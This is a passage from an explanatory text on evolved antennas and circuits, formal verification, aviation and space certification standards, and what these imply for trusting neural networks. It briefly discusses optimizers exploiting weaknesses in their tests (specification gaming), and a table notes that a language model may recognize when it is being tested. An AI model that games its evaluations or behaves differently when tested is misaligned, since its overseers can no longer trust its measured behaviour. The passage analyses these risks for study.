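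The engineers chose the general form, a row of metal crosses along a central line, and the search set their sizes and spacing. Linden and colleagues ran it in three stages:

1. About 150 evolutionary runs tested up to 50,000 designs each.
2. A simpler search took the best design from each run and tried up to 100,000 random changes to it, in order to improve it further.
3. The 23 best results went through another search of up to 100,000 trials each.

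Together these stages could test almost 25 million candidates. Most of the 23 finalists came very close to the specification, and one exceeded it. Gain above 15.25 dBic straight ahead or 10.25 dBic to the side added nothing to the score, which left a margin of a quarter of a decibel for errors in the simulation.

A margin that small gives little protection when one winner is chosen from millions of candidates. The team therefore reanalysed the winning design with a more accurate simulator, WIPL-D, and used another evolutionary search to make small adjustments. It built and measured the element only after these steps, and the measurements agreed with the simulation.

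The specification limited how much power the element could radiate in unwanted directions, but the score used in the search did not include this requirement. The finished element kept such radiation low anyway, which Linden and colleagues describe as a side effect of high gain straight ahead. An antenna that concentrates most of its power in one direction has less left for the others, but the remaining power could still collect in one narrow side beam, so engineers have to measure the whole pattern.

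The evolved element also simplified the satellite, because a single design met the requirements for both types in the original specification, one for receiving only and one for both transmitting and receiving. Linden and colleagues wrote, however, that mission managers would decide whether to use it or an antenna designed by people. Friedrich, in *Antennas Prove Feasibility Of Future Space Arrays*, describes prototype elements for the next generation of these satellites, which engineers had presented in a journal in 2008. She names a helix, a short backfire antenna, which bounces its signal between two reflectors, and a corrugated horn. None matches the evolved row of crosses, so the managers may have preferred another design even though the evolved one had passed its laboratory tests.

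## Evolved circuits that can be proved correct

The evidence for NASA's antenna came from measurements at a limited number of angles and frequencies. For some evolved digital circuits, engineers can prove that the output is right for every possible input. The proof depends only on the gates and their connections, so it holds whether a person or a search program arranged them.

An evolved circuit can be proved correct only if it follows the rules of digital design, so that a logic diagram fully describes its behaviour, and its specification gives the right output for every input. Adders can meet both conditions, since arithmetic determines the correct sum for any inputs.

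Suppose a search evolves an adder for two 4-bit numbers. Each number has 16 possible values, which makes 256 pairs. A computer can simulate all of them almost instantly, and if every sum is right, the adder's logic is correct. For two 64-bit numbers, there are 2<sup>128</sup> pairs, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years.

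Engineers can use a symbolic proof to check whole groups of inputs at once instead of testing each input separately. A simple adder works like addition on paper, with one stage for each column. Each stage receives two bits and a carry from the stage before, so it has only eight possible inputs. If every stage gives the right sum and carry for all eight, the first stage passes the right carry to the second, the second to the third, and so on, so the whole adder is correct. For a 64-bit adder, that takes 64 × 8 = 512 checks. An evolved adder may not be divided into such stages, so engineers need a method that doesn't depend on them.

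### Comparing two circuits with a satisfiability solver

A satisfiability (SAT) solver is a program that looks for a way to make a set of logical statements true together. Engineers use it to compare a new circuit with a trusted reference as follows:

1. They connect both circuits to the same inputs.
2. They join each pair of matching outputs with an XOR gate, which gives 1 only if its two inputs differ.
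3. They combine the XOR gates into one final signal, which is 1 if the circuits disagree on any output.
4. A program translates every gate into short statements. For an AND gate with inputs a and b and output y, these are "y or not a or not b", "a or not y" and "b or not y". All three hold only when y has the value an AND gate would give.
5. The solver looks for values that satisfy every statement and make the final signal 1.

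If the solver finds such values, they include an input for which the circuits produce different outputs. If it proves that none exist, the circuits are equivalent.

Suppose the reference is a single XOR gate and the search replaces it with an OR gate. The solver finds the input a = 1, b = 1, for which XOR gives 0 and OR gives 1. If the search instead builds a circuit that outputs 1 only when "a or b" is true and "a and b" is false, the solver finds no disagreement, because both this circuit and XOR output 1 only when exactly one input is 1.

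On larger circuits, a modern solver tries a value, derives what follows from it, and records the cause whenever it reaches a contradiction. It can then skip every other combination of values that includes that cause. This often works well, but no known method is fast for all circuits.

### Putting the proof inside the search

Vasicek and Sekanina (2011), in *Formal Verification of Candidate Solutions for Post-Synthesis Evolutionary Optimization in Evolvable Hardware*, used this equivalence check to score candidates. They started with a correct circuit from a conventional design tool and ran a search to reduce its gate count. The search stored the circuit as a list of numbers giving each gate's type and the sources of its inputs, and changed one number at a time. Candidates that failed the check got the worst possible score, and the rest were scored on how few gates they used.

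They compared the time per candidate with that of a fast exhaustive test, using circuits that report whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even:

| Inputs | Exhaustive test | SAT solver |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.04 ms | 0.35 ms |
| 18 | 1.2 ms | 0.72 ms |
| 24 | 139 ms | 0.90 ms |
| 32 | About 57 seconds (extrapolated) | 1.35 ms |

For small circuits, it is quicker just to try every input. The solver wins from about 18 inputs upwards, and its time hardly grows.

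Vasicek and Sekanina also tried 11 standard benchmark circuits that a conventional tool had already optimized. These had 22 to 128 inputs and 67 to 1,408 gates. In the best of 100 twelve-hour runs, the largest shrank from 1,408 gates to 990, and another from 235 to 98. Their abstract gives an average reduction of 37.8 percent, but the results they list for the 11 circuits average about 33 percent.

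Vasicek (2015), in *Cartesian GP in Optimization of Combinational Circuits with Hundreds of Inputs*, extended the method to 100 circuits, the largest with 16,158 gates and 2,176 inputs. The program first simulated each candidate on some random inputs, which quickly exposed most of the bad ones, and sent only those that passed to the solver. In 15 minutes it removed an average of 34 percent of the gates, compared with 21 percent for the solver alone.

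Only about 0.5 percent of the generations in Vasicek's experiments produced a circuit equivalent to its parent, so the search depended on rejecting many wrong circuits. Random testing alone could not always do this. For five of the 100 circuits, more than half of the faulty candidates passed the simulation even with 2,048 random inputs.

### Searching for circuits that are easy to prove

Multipliers are much harder for a SAT solver than adders, and Vasicek and Sekanina warn that their method may perform badly on them. Češka, Matyáš and colleagues (2020) dealt with this in *Adaptive Verifiability-Driven Strategy for Evolutionary Approximation of Arithmetic Circuits* by limiting the time the solver could spend on each candidate. A candidate the solver could not decide within the limit got the lowest score, as if it had been wrong. The search therefore favoured circuits that were quick to check.

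Their circuits were approximate, meaning that they gave slightly wrong answers in exchange for using less power. The specification was a limit on the worst error:

worst-case error = largest value, over all inputs, of | exact output − approximate output | / (2<sup>m</sup> − 1)

Here m is the number of output bits. Suppose a 4-bit adder with a 5-bit output ignores the lowest bit of each number. Its worst error is 2, which occurs when both ignored bits are 1, so the formula gives 2/31, or about 6.5 percent. The solver must show that no input produces an error above the limit.

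Češka and colleagues report that other researchers had estimated the error of 16-bit adders from 10<sup>8</sup> test inputs. Those inputs cover only about 2 percent of the 2<sup>32</sup> possible pairs, so the worst case could be among the untested ones. Češka and colleagues' own method produced 32-bit multipliers and 24-bit dividers with proven error limits.

The search must sometimes discard a good circuit because the solver can't check it within the time limit. To reduce this loss, Češka and colleagues let the program adjust the limit during the run, usually allowing more time towards the end. Their approach makes ease of proof a design requirement.

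### Circuits that report their own faults

A correct design can still fail if a part breaks. Michael Garvie and Thompson began evolving circuits that detect their own faults in 2003. Garvie and Husbands (2019), in *Automatic Synthesis of Totally Self-Checking Circuits*, developed the method further. A totally self-checking circuit has two properties:

- **Self-testing:** every fault on an agreed list triggers an error signal for at least one normal input.
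- **Fault-secure:** no fault on the list ever causes a wrong output without an error signal.

Their list contained every "stuck-at" fault, in which one input or output of a gate stays at 0 or 1. The usual protection is to build a second copy of the circuit and compare the outputs, which takes many extra gates.

The search first selected for correct outputs, then for the two self-checking properties, and finally for small size. The self-checking scores were:

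self-testing = 1 / (1 + 25u)

fault-secure = 1 / (1 + 200v)

Here u is the number of faults that never trigger the error signal, and v is the number of combinations of fault and input that give a wrong output without triggering it. A single such combination reduces the second score from 1 to about 0.005. The simulator tried every input with every gate output stuck at 0 and at 1, and worked out the effect of faults at gate inputs from the results, so a perfect score amounted to a proof by exhaustion.

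One of the evolved designs, circuit A, has 4 inputs, 10 outputs and 28 gates, so there were 28 × 2 × 16 = 896 combinations of faulty gate output and input to simulate. Ten of its gates were added for checking, while duplicating the circuit and comparing the outputs would have added 72. Across the benchmarks, the evolved circuits needed on average 23 percent of the extra gates that duplication would have needed. All of these circuits were small, with at most seven inputs and at most 64 gates before the checking logic was added, but some runs still took two weeks on 150 processors.

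Garvie and Husbands confirmed the result for circuit A with Boolean algebra and a proof by hand. They also worked out the circuit's main trick, a variation on parity checking in which some outputs help to check others. They did not fully explain how the circuit works, although they thought a full explanation was possible. Thompson's tone discriminator also lacks a complete explanation, but circuit A is easier to accept because reviewers can check every case that its guarantee covers.

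The guarantee assumes that the circuit receives all its normal inputs between one fault and the next. Otherwise a second fault could occur before the first had triggered the error signal, and together they could produce an undetected wrong answer. The guarantee also does not cover faults missing from the list, such as two wires touching.

### Checking a controller before it runs

The circuits above have no memory, so each output depends only on the current input. A controller also has to remember what it has already done. In *How to Evolve Safe Control Strategies*, Greenwood and Song (2002) proposed evolving controllers for spacecraft that meet unexpected conditions too far from Earth to wait for instructions. Each candidate would be a finite state machine, a list of states with rules for moving between them. A bad candidate could damage the spacecraft during testing, so a program would first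 check each one for safety.

The technique is called model checking. The program starts with the forbidden states, adds every state that can lead to one of them in a single step, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. If the starting state is not in the final set, the controller can never reach a forbidden state.

Suppose a thruster controller starts in "idle", moves to "warming up", then to "firing", and back to "idle". A forbidden state, "igniting with the valve shut", can be reached only from "purging". The final set contains only these two states. The controller is safe because no rule leads from the other three into "purging". If a mutation adds a step from "warming up" to "purging", the set grows to include "warming up" and then "idle", the starting state, so the program discards the candidate.

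Greenwood and Song would then test the safe candidates on the spacecraft to see which worked best. Their two-page proposal reports no experiments. They argue that the safety guarantee holds because the state machine describes every aspect of the control strategy. That description is enough to prove a rule about the controller's own commands, such as never igniting with the valve shut. To prove that a fuel tank will not overheat, engineers would also need a model of the tank.

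### AlphaEvolve's arithmetic circuit

The best-known recent case comes from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which introduced a system of the same name that evolves computer code. The changes come from language models rather than random mutation, and automated tests score the results. One proposal removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication in a Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's AI chip. For example, if a 10-bit signal never goes above 200, its top two bits are always 0 and the circuit can omit them.

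Google DeepMind reports that the new version had to pass "robust verification methods" to confirm that it still worked correctly. It does not specify in the announcement whether these included a formal equivalence check. Google's chip designers also validated the change. The change had modest practical value because tools used later in the design flow found the same improvement independently.

According to the 2025 announcement, Google integrated the change into an upcoming TPU. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quoted its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as saying that a "counterintuitive" circuit from the system had gone into the silicon of next-generation TPUs. It is not clear whether he meant the same circuit. Neither announcement names the chip or reports that a chip containing the circuit is in use. The announcements are good evidence that a chip maker accepted an evolved change into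 a commercial design, but weaker evidence about how the circuit has performed.

AlphaEvolve wrote its proposal in Verilog, a standard hardware description language, so engineers could read the change as well as test it. Thompson's configuration bits came with no readable description. But readable code can still be wrong, and not every such system uses proof. *Verilog-Evolve* (2026), which also uses language models to improve Verilog designs, checks correctness by simulating them on a set of tests. Vasicek's five difficult circuits show that this kind of testing can miss many errors.

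### What the digital rules exclude

The methods that compare circuits without memory do not allow feedback. Vasicek and Sekanina let each gate take signals only from earlier gates. Garvie and Husbands' program broke any loop it found by connecting a gate in the loop to one of the circuit's inputs instead. Model checking can handle feedback in ordinary clocked circuits, but Thompson's circuit had loops and no clock.

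The tone discriminator used those loops, together with an unidentified physical effect, to measure time. The first circuit in his run to respond to frequency had the same logic diagram as its parent, so an equivalence checker would have found no difference between them. Engineers who want this kind of proof have to give up circuits that depend on such effects, along with any silicon those circuits might save.

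Requiring proof also limits where the search can begin. An equivalence check gives only a yes or a no, and a random circuit almost always gets a no, so a search that starts from random circuits has nothing to improve on. Vasicek and Sekanina therefore needed a working circuit at the start, and they acknowledge that many applications do not have one. The search can still find unusual arrangements of gates, as circuit A shows, but it was improving a known solution, whereas Thompson's search began with random bits.

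### What a proof does not cover

An equivalence proof applies to the logic diagram, and the finished chip can still fail for other reasons. Vasicek and Sekanina did not consider how to place the gates on a chip or route the wires between them, both of which affect how long signals take to arrive. Engineers have to check the timing separately, as they would for a circuit designed by a person.

Circuit A's longest path from input to output grew from three gate delays to five when the search added self-checking. If the surrounding system allowed time for only four, the circuit would sometimes produce its output too late, although every proof about its logic would still be valid. The specification did not cover speed, so nothing required the search to preserve it.

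The reference can also be wrong. If the original adder gives the wrong answer for one pair of numbers, an equivalent circuit gives the same wrong answer. The specification may also depend on an assumption that later stops being true. In the 10-bit example, removing the top two bits is safe only while the signal stays below 256. If another team changes the part that produces the signal and the signal reaches 300, the smaller circuit will read it as 44.

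## What hardware and aviation rules ask about how a design came about

Space test standards deal mainly with how a finished item behaves when shaken, heated and cooled. Civil aviation has similar tests, but its main standard for complex electronics, DO-254, also requires records of the design process. An evolved artifact may pass the tests but will lack some of those records.

### What space test standards require

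NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which managed Space Technology 5, has a general specification for environmental tests. Milne and Kaufman report in *General Environmental Verification Specification* that Goddard's flight projects had used it for 17 years as the starting point for their own test programmes. The current version is NASA's *General Environmental Verification Standard (GEVS) for GSFC Flight Programs and Projects* (2021). It covers hardware for Goddard's missions even if another NASA centre develops that hardware, as Ames did with the evolved antenna. The project manager decides how to adapt the guidelines to each mission.

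The tests are harsher than the expected flight conditions, partly to expose poor workmanship, such as a bad solder joint that comes loose under random vibration. NASA counts an item as failed if its performance deteriorates in a way that could stop it meeting its requirements at any time in the mission, even if its readings are still within limits. If engineers change the design after a failure, they repeat any earlier tests the change affects.

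*Testing* (2022), a comparable standard from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), states what engineers must accomplish and leaves them to organize the work. It uses one margin to check the workmanship of each flight unit and a larger one to check the design. If a box will be between 0 and 40 °C in orbit and the margins are 5 and 10 degrees, flight units must work from −5 to 45 °C, and the unit that qualifies the design from −10 to 50 °C.

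Such tests can catch a mistake even if nobody knows where it came from. In a polarity test, for example, engineers follow a signal from a satellite's sensors to its actuators to check that the satellite would turn the right way. ECSS notes that a reversed sign can come from a document, a wiring fault, a badly mounted sensor or the software, and can cause the loss of the satellite.

Space agencies also examine the design. NASA lists design reviews, reliability assessments and the selection of parts and materials alongside the tests. The ECSS test standard excludes stand-alone software and individual electronic parts. Separate European standards for software and for developing chips such as FPGAs cover the work from the requirements onwards. So space engineers, like aviation engineers, want more than test results when an item contains complex logic.

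### What DO-254 adds

RTCA, a US standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, published DO-254 (ED-80 in Europe) in 2000. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it as a way to show that airborne electronics meet the safety rules. The amount of work it requires depends on what a failure could do, from Level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to Level E, where it has no effect on safety.

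At the more demanding levels, a manufacturer has to:

1. plan the work and agree the plan with the certification authority
2. record the requirements, including those that arise from its own design choices
3. trace each requirement to the part of the design that implements it and to the test that checks it
4. verify the hardware against the requirements, with someone other than the designer doing the checking at Levels A and B
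5. keep every version of the design under control, so that no change goes unrecorded
6. give the factory enough information to build identical units

Levels A and B also call for engineers to identify the hardware paths along which a fault could cause a dangerous failure, and to support each path with further evidence. They might use redundant hardware, a record of safe service, a formal proof, or an elemental analysis, which checks that the tests have exercised every element of the design.

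Manufacturers must also assess their design tools, but a tool needs no qualification if someone independently checks its output. EASA (2026) applied a similar principle to AI-based tools in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The genetic algorithms that evolve hardware are also design tools, so a manufacturer could argue that nobody needs to trust the search as long as someone thoroughly checks the result.

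### Why a chip gets more scrutiny than a bracket

DO-254 classifies hardware as simple if thorough testing and analysis can show that it works correctly in all foreseeable conditions. All other hardware is complex and needs the full design record.

A metal bracket's response to load changes smoothly, so if it holds 1,000 newtons and also 1,500, engineers can be confident that it will hold 1,250. Digital logic does not allow this inference. In binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so going from 7 to 8 changes all four bits and may send signals through different gates. Unless engineers know how the gates are connected, they can infer little about the circuit's answer for 8 from a correct answer for 7.

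Memory makes faults even harder to find by testing. Suppose a controller counts hundredths of a second in a 32-bit register, which returns to zero after about 497 days. A month of testing will not reveal a fault that occurs at that moment, but a reviewer who reads the design can see the register's width and calculate when the count will reset.

The design record helps a reviewer find such errors, though it is indirect evidence, because a careful team can still make mistakes.

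### A thought experiment with Thompson's circuit

Neither of the two main cases went through civil certification, so this example is hypothetical, and a real authority might judge the details differently. Suppose a manufacturer wants to use the tone discriminator in a cockpit to select one of two warnings, and the safety assessment puts it at Level C. The table also lists the additional evidence the circuit would need at Levels A and B.

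| DO-254 activity | How Thompson's circuit would do |
|---|---|
| Recording requirements | Possible. The manufacturer could specify the two tones, the outputs, the response time and the temperature range |
| Recording requirements that arise from the design | Incomplete. Experiments revealed the need for a particular chip and a narrow temperature range, but there may be other conditions that nobody has found |
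| Tracing requirements to the design | Fails below the level of the whole circuit, because no cell has a recorded purpose |
| Testing against requirements | Passes for the two tones near 31 °C, fails over a normal range of cockpit temperatures |
| Independent checking | Possible, since anyone with the chip can repeat the measurements |
| Configuration control | Easy for the 1,800 bits, but the record must also identify the individual chip and the corner of it that holds the circuit |
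| Building identical units | Fails, because the same bits performed worse on a second chip |
| Additional analysis at Levels A and B | Partial. Clamping showed which cells matter, but nobody knows how the circuit measures time |

The circuit would fail because its cells have no stated purpose, but it would also fail on temperature and manufacture. An authority would reject a circuit for those failures even if its design record were perfect.

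Space test standards would also rule out Thompson's evolved circuit. Even if heaters on a spacecraft held the chip's case at exactly 31.2 °C, a qualification margin of 10 degrees would require the circuit to work from 21.2 to 41.2 °C, and Thompson saw occasional errors when the case cooled to 23.5 °C.

ECSS forbids development tests on qualification or flight models, so engineers must be able to develop a design on one unit and build it on another. Thompson's search loaded up to 250,000 candidate circuits onto the same chip that later held the finished one. If those trials count as development tests, that chip cannot fly, and moving the circuit to a fresh chip would change its behaviour because it was tuned to the original.

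An evolved circuit that follows the usual digital rules would do much better. Vasicek and Sekanina began with a conventional circuit, and their search kept only smaller versions that a solver had proved equivalent. A manufacturer could trace the requirements to the original circuit and use the proof to show that the smaller one does the same thing. Conventional synthesis tools also produce arrangements of gates that nobody chose individually, and engineers already accept those if they can check the result against a readable description. The manufacturer would still have to check timing and everything else the proof leaves out, but the random search would not be a serious obstacle.

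### Why the antenna fits the test-based rules

ECSS defines a full functional test as one that covers every function in every operating mode, including backup modes and all foreseen transitions between modes. This is demanding for a computer, but the antenna is a bent wire with no logic or memory, so it has only one mode and no transitions to test. Its performance varies with angle and frequency, and engineers can measure it at small steps in both and rely on physics for the values in between.

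The main threats to the evolved antenna in flight are physical, and environmental tests like the mission's own can reveal that kind of damage. NASA's wider verification process also includes models of the hardware and tests to validate those models. The antenna already had a model, because the search had used one to score every candidate.

Civil aviation would probably treat an antenna in much the same way. Its environmental test standard, DO-160, covers conditions such as temperature, vibration, lightning and icing. An antenna on the outside of an airliner would face some tests that the NASA antenna did not have to pass, but engineers could run them without explaining each bend in the wire.

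### What learning assurance puts in place of traceability

Aviation engineers now face the same missing record with neural networks. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) mentions seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path as tasks that conventional methods cannot readily solve. A trained network may perform these tasks well.

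SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to prepare aviation standards for certifying AI. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* presents the committee's analysis of why existing standards are not reliable for AI. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, summarizes the problem. Existing standards are based on the assumptions that engineers work from requirements and models, that people design hardware and software for other people to understand, and that source code can be traced to what the system has to do. In machine learning, a machine develops the low-level design from data. Thompson's 1,800 bits were also a low-level design that a machine developed, though not from data.

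EASA's approach to trained components is "learning assurance", which its 2024 concept paper defines as the planned work that gives enough confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, handle inputs it has not seen before and remain robust. EASA keeps the conventional approach for the system as a whole and changes it only at the level where training replaces design.

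Suppose a company trains a network to find the runway in camera images. The work would go roughly as follows:

1. The company defines the conditions in which the network may operate, such as daylight, visibility above 5 km and a range of approach angles.
2. It collects and labels images that represent those conditions. If it distinguishes four kinds of light, five kinds of weather and ten distances, there are 200 combinations, and it has to show that the data cover them adequately.
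3. It records the network's structure, the data and the training procedure, so that a reviewer knows exactly which process produced the weights.
4. It tests the trained network on images that played no part in training, including unusual and degraded ones.
5. It installs the network on the aircraft's computer and checks that it still performs as it did in development.

A requirement such as "find the runway at 3 km in rain" can then be traced to a set of images and a test result, but not to any particular weight. EASA says the data get so much attention because engineers cannot separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process that produced it.

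Asking the same questions would have exposed the weaknesses of Thompson's experiment early. His search used two tones, one chip and one room, which do not represent a customer's conditions. He later planned to use ten chips to make the trials more representative. But this approach depends on people thinking of the right conditions, and a data set can have gaps that nobody foresaw, just as Layzell did not foresee his radio receiver.

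The hardest part is providing evidence of generalization, meaning good performance on new inputs. One of EASA's objectives concerns generalization bounds, which are limits on how much worse a model might do in use than in testing. Showing that errors are rare takes many tests. If a component's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This chance is 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so an engineer needs about 300,000 tests without an error to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 in 100,000.

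This holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Consecutive video frames of one landing look almost the same, so 300,000 frames from 100 landings are much weaker evidence than 300,000 separate landings. Relying on testing alone also becomes impractical for the most critical functions. Aviation authorities expect a catastrophic failure to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating that would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure.

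Testing cannot demonstrate the reliability required for Level A, even in conventional electronics, which is why DO-254 relies so heavily on the design process. With a trained network, engineers lose much of the evidence that process provides and have to replace it with statistical evidence, which falls far short of what Level A requires. EASA acknowledges that engineers may not always be able to open the "black box" and includes measures to reduce the remaining risk.

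### Where the rules stand in 2026

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA decided to accept no trained components at Levels A or B in aircraft at first, because experience was limited and there were not yet accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled training data, the highest level it would accept was Level D.

The concept paper is guidance without the force of regulation. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA's responses were still pending in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial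 and error, and to advanced automation that may operate with no person present.

The SAE and EUROCAE standard is also unfinished. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

| Document | Status in autumn 2026 | Covers | Leaves out |
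|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed rules (NPA 2025-07) | Comments closed, responses pending | Systems that assist people or cooperate with them, using supervised or unsupervised learning | Reinforcement learning, hybrid and generative AI, advanced automation |
| EASA's concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, comments closed in August | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Has no binding force |
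| ARP6983/ED-324, first issue | Draft | Supervised learning completed before use, up to Level C in aircraft | Levels A and B, learning during use, reinforcement learning, information security, human factors |

Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes the exclusions from EASA's proposed rules. The draft standard and EASA's rules set the same limit for aircraft equipment but not for air traffic management, where the draft standard extends to software assurance level 2, which EASA's 2024 paper excluded. The draft standard could therefore cover a component that is too critical for EASA to accept, unless EASA changes its limit.

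An evolved circuit like Thompson's would not fit the draft standard well. The process resembled supervised learning, since his tones had known labels and the search ended before the circuit was used. But SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software, and supporting hardware such as processors and memory is assessed separately, whereas the behaviour of Thompson's bits depends on the silicon they run on.

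### A neural network in an F-15

Learning during flight is outside the scope of the first SAE and EUROCAE standard, but NASA had already tried it in the mid-2000s on a modified F-15 research aircraft. A neural network adjusted the flight controls and was meant to keep the aircraft controllable after damage. In one series of tests, engineers simulated a jammed stabilator, a movable tail surface. The network generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch, but the pilot tended to overcorrect in roll, which can set up a growing oscillation. NASA limited the network's authority and the conditions in which it could operate, and either the pilot or an automatic monitor could switch back to the conventional controls. Switching back was a strong safeguard because the damage was only simulated, so the pilot would then have an undamaged aircraft. After real damage, the conventional controls might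 not have been enough, and the pilot would have depended much more on the network.

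## What carries over to neural networks and what does not

NASA flew its antenna although nobody could give a reason for each bend, and Thompson's circuit worked although nobody could explain how it kept time. These cases support three lessons for neural networks. The first is that good test results can replace a design rationale. The second, more cautious lesson is that they can do so only for parts with short specifications and well-understood physics. The third is that an automated search will exploit any weakness in its tests.

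### The case for relying on test results

The best reason not to insist on a design rationale is that it can be wrong. For many years surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because a theory of the disease implied that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed that the theory was false. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. If a network detects a disease more accurately than any alternative, refusing to use it because nobody can explain it leaves some patients undiagnosed.

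The antenna fits this argument. The evolved antenna suited the mission's ground station, while the contractor's helix, which had a conventional rationale, no longer did.

Careful defenders of black boxes would approve a network only for the task on which it has been tested, as a regulator approves a drug for a particular disease. They would also test it on data from several places, compare it with current practice and keep checking it in use. Accepting a black box is easier to justify when mistakes do little harm. For example, a network that outlines the grains in a microscope image can get a few pixels wrong and still save a student weeks of work.

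Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, disputes the assumption that accuracy requires a black box. When the data are meaningful quantities, such as a person's age and number of past crimes, simple models often predict as well as complex ones. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the competing algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The team gained more from interpreting its results, because doing so exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

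Rudin is also sceptical of explanations added after a model is built. A simple model that agrees with a black box in 90 percent of cases misdescribes it in the other 10 percent, and even where the two agree, the simple model may be using different information. She proposes restricting the model's form from the start so that people can follow it. Researchers who evolve digital circuits do something similar when they allow only designs that a solver can check.

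She writes that she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box. Engineers can calculate how any bent wire will radiate, so the antenna is not a complete black box and does not refute her. Language models are a harder case for her, since nobody has built a simple, readable model that can hold a conversation as well as they do.

Critics and defenders of black-box models both cite a network that learned from hospital records to predict deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk. They did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Critics conclude that doctors need a model they can read and correct. Defenders reply that the prediction was right for patients who get the usual care, and that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs that care.

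Similarly, the perfect score of Thompson's circuit on two square waves did not show that it was timing single pulses. So even someone who accepts an artifact because of its test results needs to know what those tests measured.

### The case for treating the antenna as an exception

The main reason for caution comes from the antenna's developers, who said that wider use of the method depends on fast and accurate simulators. No such simulator exists for the effects of a chatbot's advice on the people who read it.

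Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in the safety of critical computer systems, reach a similar limit from conventional engineering. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they explain that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of how a critical component behaves. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they would place as little trust as possible in the learned part and surround it with simpler parts that people can check.

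Bloomfield and Rushby give one reason for this in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024). Unlike NASA's antenna, a self-driving car has to perceive its surroundings. It needs an internal model of the road and the vehicles around it before it can choose what to do. A learned perception system builds that model, and in their view nobody can assure the model's accuracy. A guard that relies on the same cameras and the same kind of network may miss the same pedestrian.

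### The warning about exploited tests

A working optimizer can still exploit a test. Thompson's search got stuck on plain wires because of a small measuring error, and Layzell's produced radio receivers. A stronger search makes the problem worse because it tries more candidates and so is more likely to find one that scores well for the wrong reason.

The antenna's success does not contradict this warning, because its developers guarded against exactly this with margins, simulated manufacturing errors and a second simulator.

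Evolved hardware plays little part in the dispute about black boxes. Defenders of black boxes draw mostly on medicine, Rudin on courts and power grids, and Bloomfield and Rushby on aircraft and cars. Researchers who use evolved circuits as evidence mainly want to show how searches behave. Bird and Layzell used their evolved radio this way, and Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected such cases alongside others from simulated evolution. Citing the antenna in support of black-box networks is therefore a fairly new argument, and anyone who makes it has to show that the antenna and the networks are alike in the relevant ways.

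### Comparing an antenna, a circuit and a language model

| Property | NASA's antenna | Thompson's circuit | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Short and nearly complete | Two tones and two voltages, with no limits for temperature or chip | No complete statement of what counts as a right answer |
| Inputs to check | 1,296 gain values in the original requirement | Two tones in the search, but any waveform in use | About 10<sup>470</sup> possible prompts of 100 tokens |
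| Trusted model of behaviour | Maxwell's equations | None that reproduces the timing | Exact weights, but no simpler theory that predicts the answers |
| Behaviour between tested points | Smooth | Steady near each tone, pulsing between 1.6 and 4.5 kHz | One changed word can reverse the right answer |
| Fallback | A helix that could do part of the job | None | Depends on the use |
| Cost of failure | Lost data from a small research mission | A spoiled experiment | From a clumsy sentence to an attack on another company |
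| Response to being tested | None | A probe may disturb it electrically | May recognize the test |

The antenna's original gain requirement covered angles from 40 to 80 degrees off the axis. At 5-degree intervals, that gives 9 angles, with 72 directions around the axis at each. Measuring all of them at two frequencies takes 9 × 72 × 2 = 1,296 values. The later requirement for the region near the axis adds 505 directions, or 1,010 values, for a total of 2,306. A motor and a receiver can easily collect that many readings.

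Physics also limits how much an antenna's pattern can change between two readings. As a rule of thumb, the narrowest feature in the pattern is about as wide, in radians, as the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. The wavelength was about 3.5 cm and the antenna had to fit inside a 15.24 cm cylinder, so its narrowest features would be about 13 degrees wide. A 5-degree grid puts at least two readings across each of them. The whole spacecraft, at about 53 cm, could produce ripples only 4 degrees wide, so measuring the combined pattern of antenna and spacecraft requires a finer grid.

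A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000<sup>100</sup> possible prompts of 100 tokens, or about 10<sup>470</sup>. Most of these are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10<sup>100</sup> prompts would remain, and ten billion tests would cover one in 10<sup>90</sup> of them.

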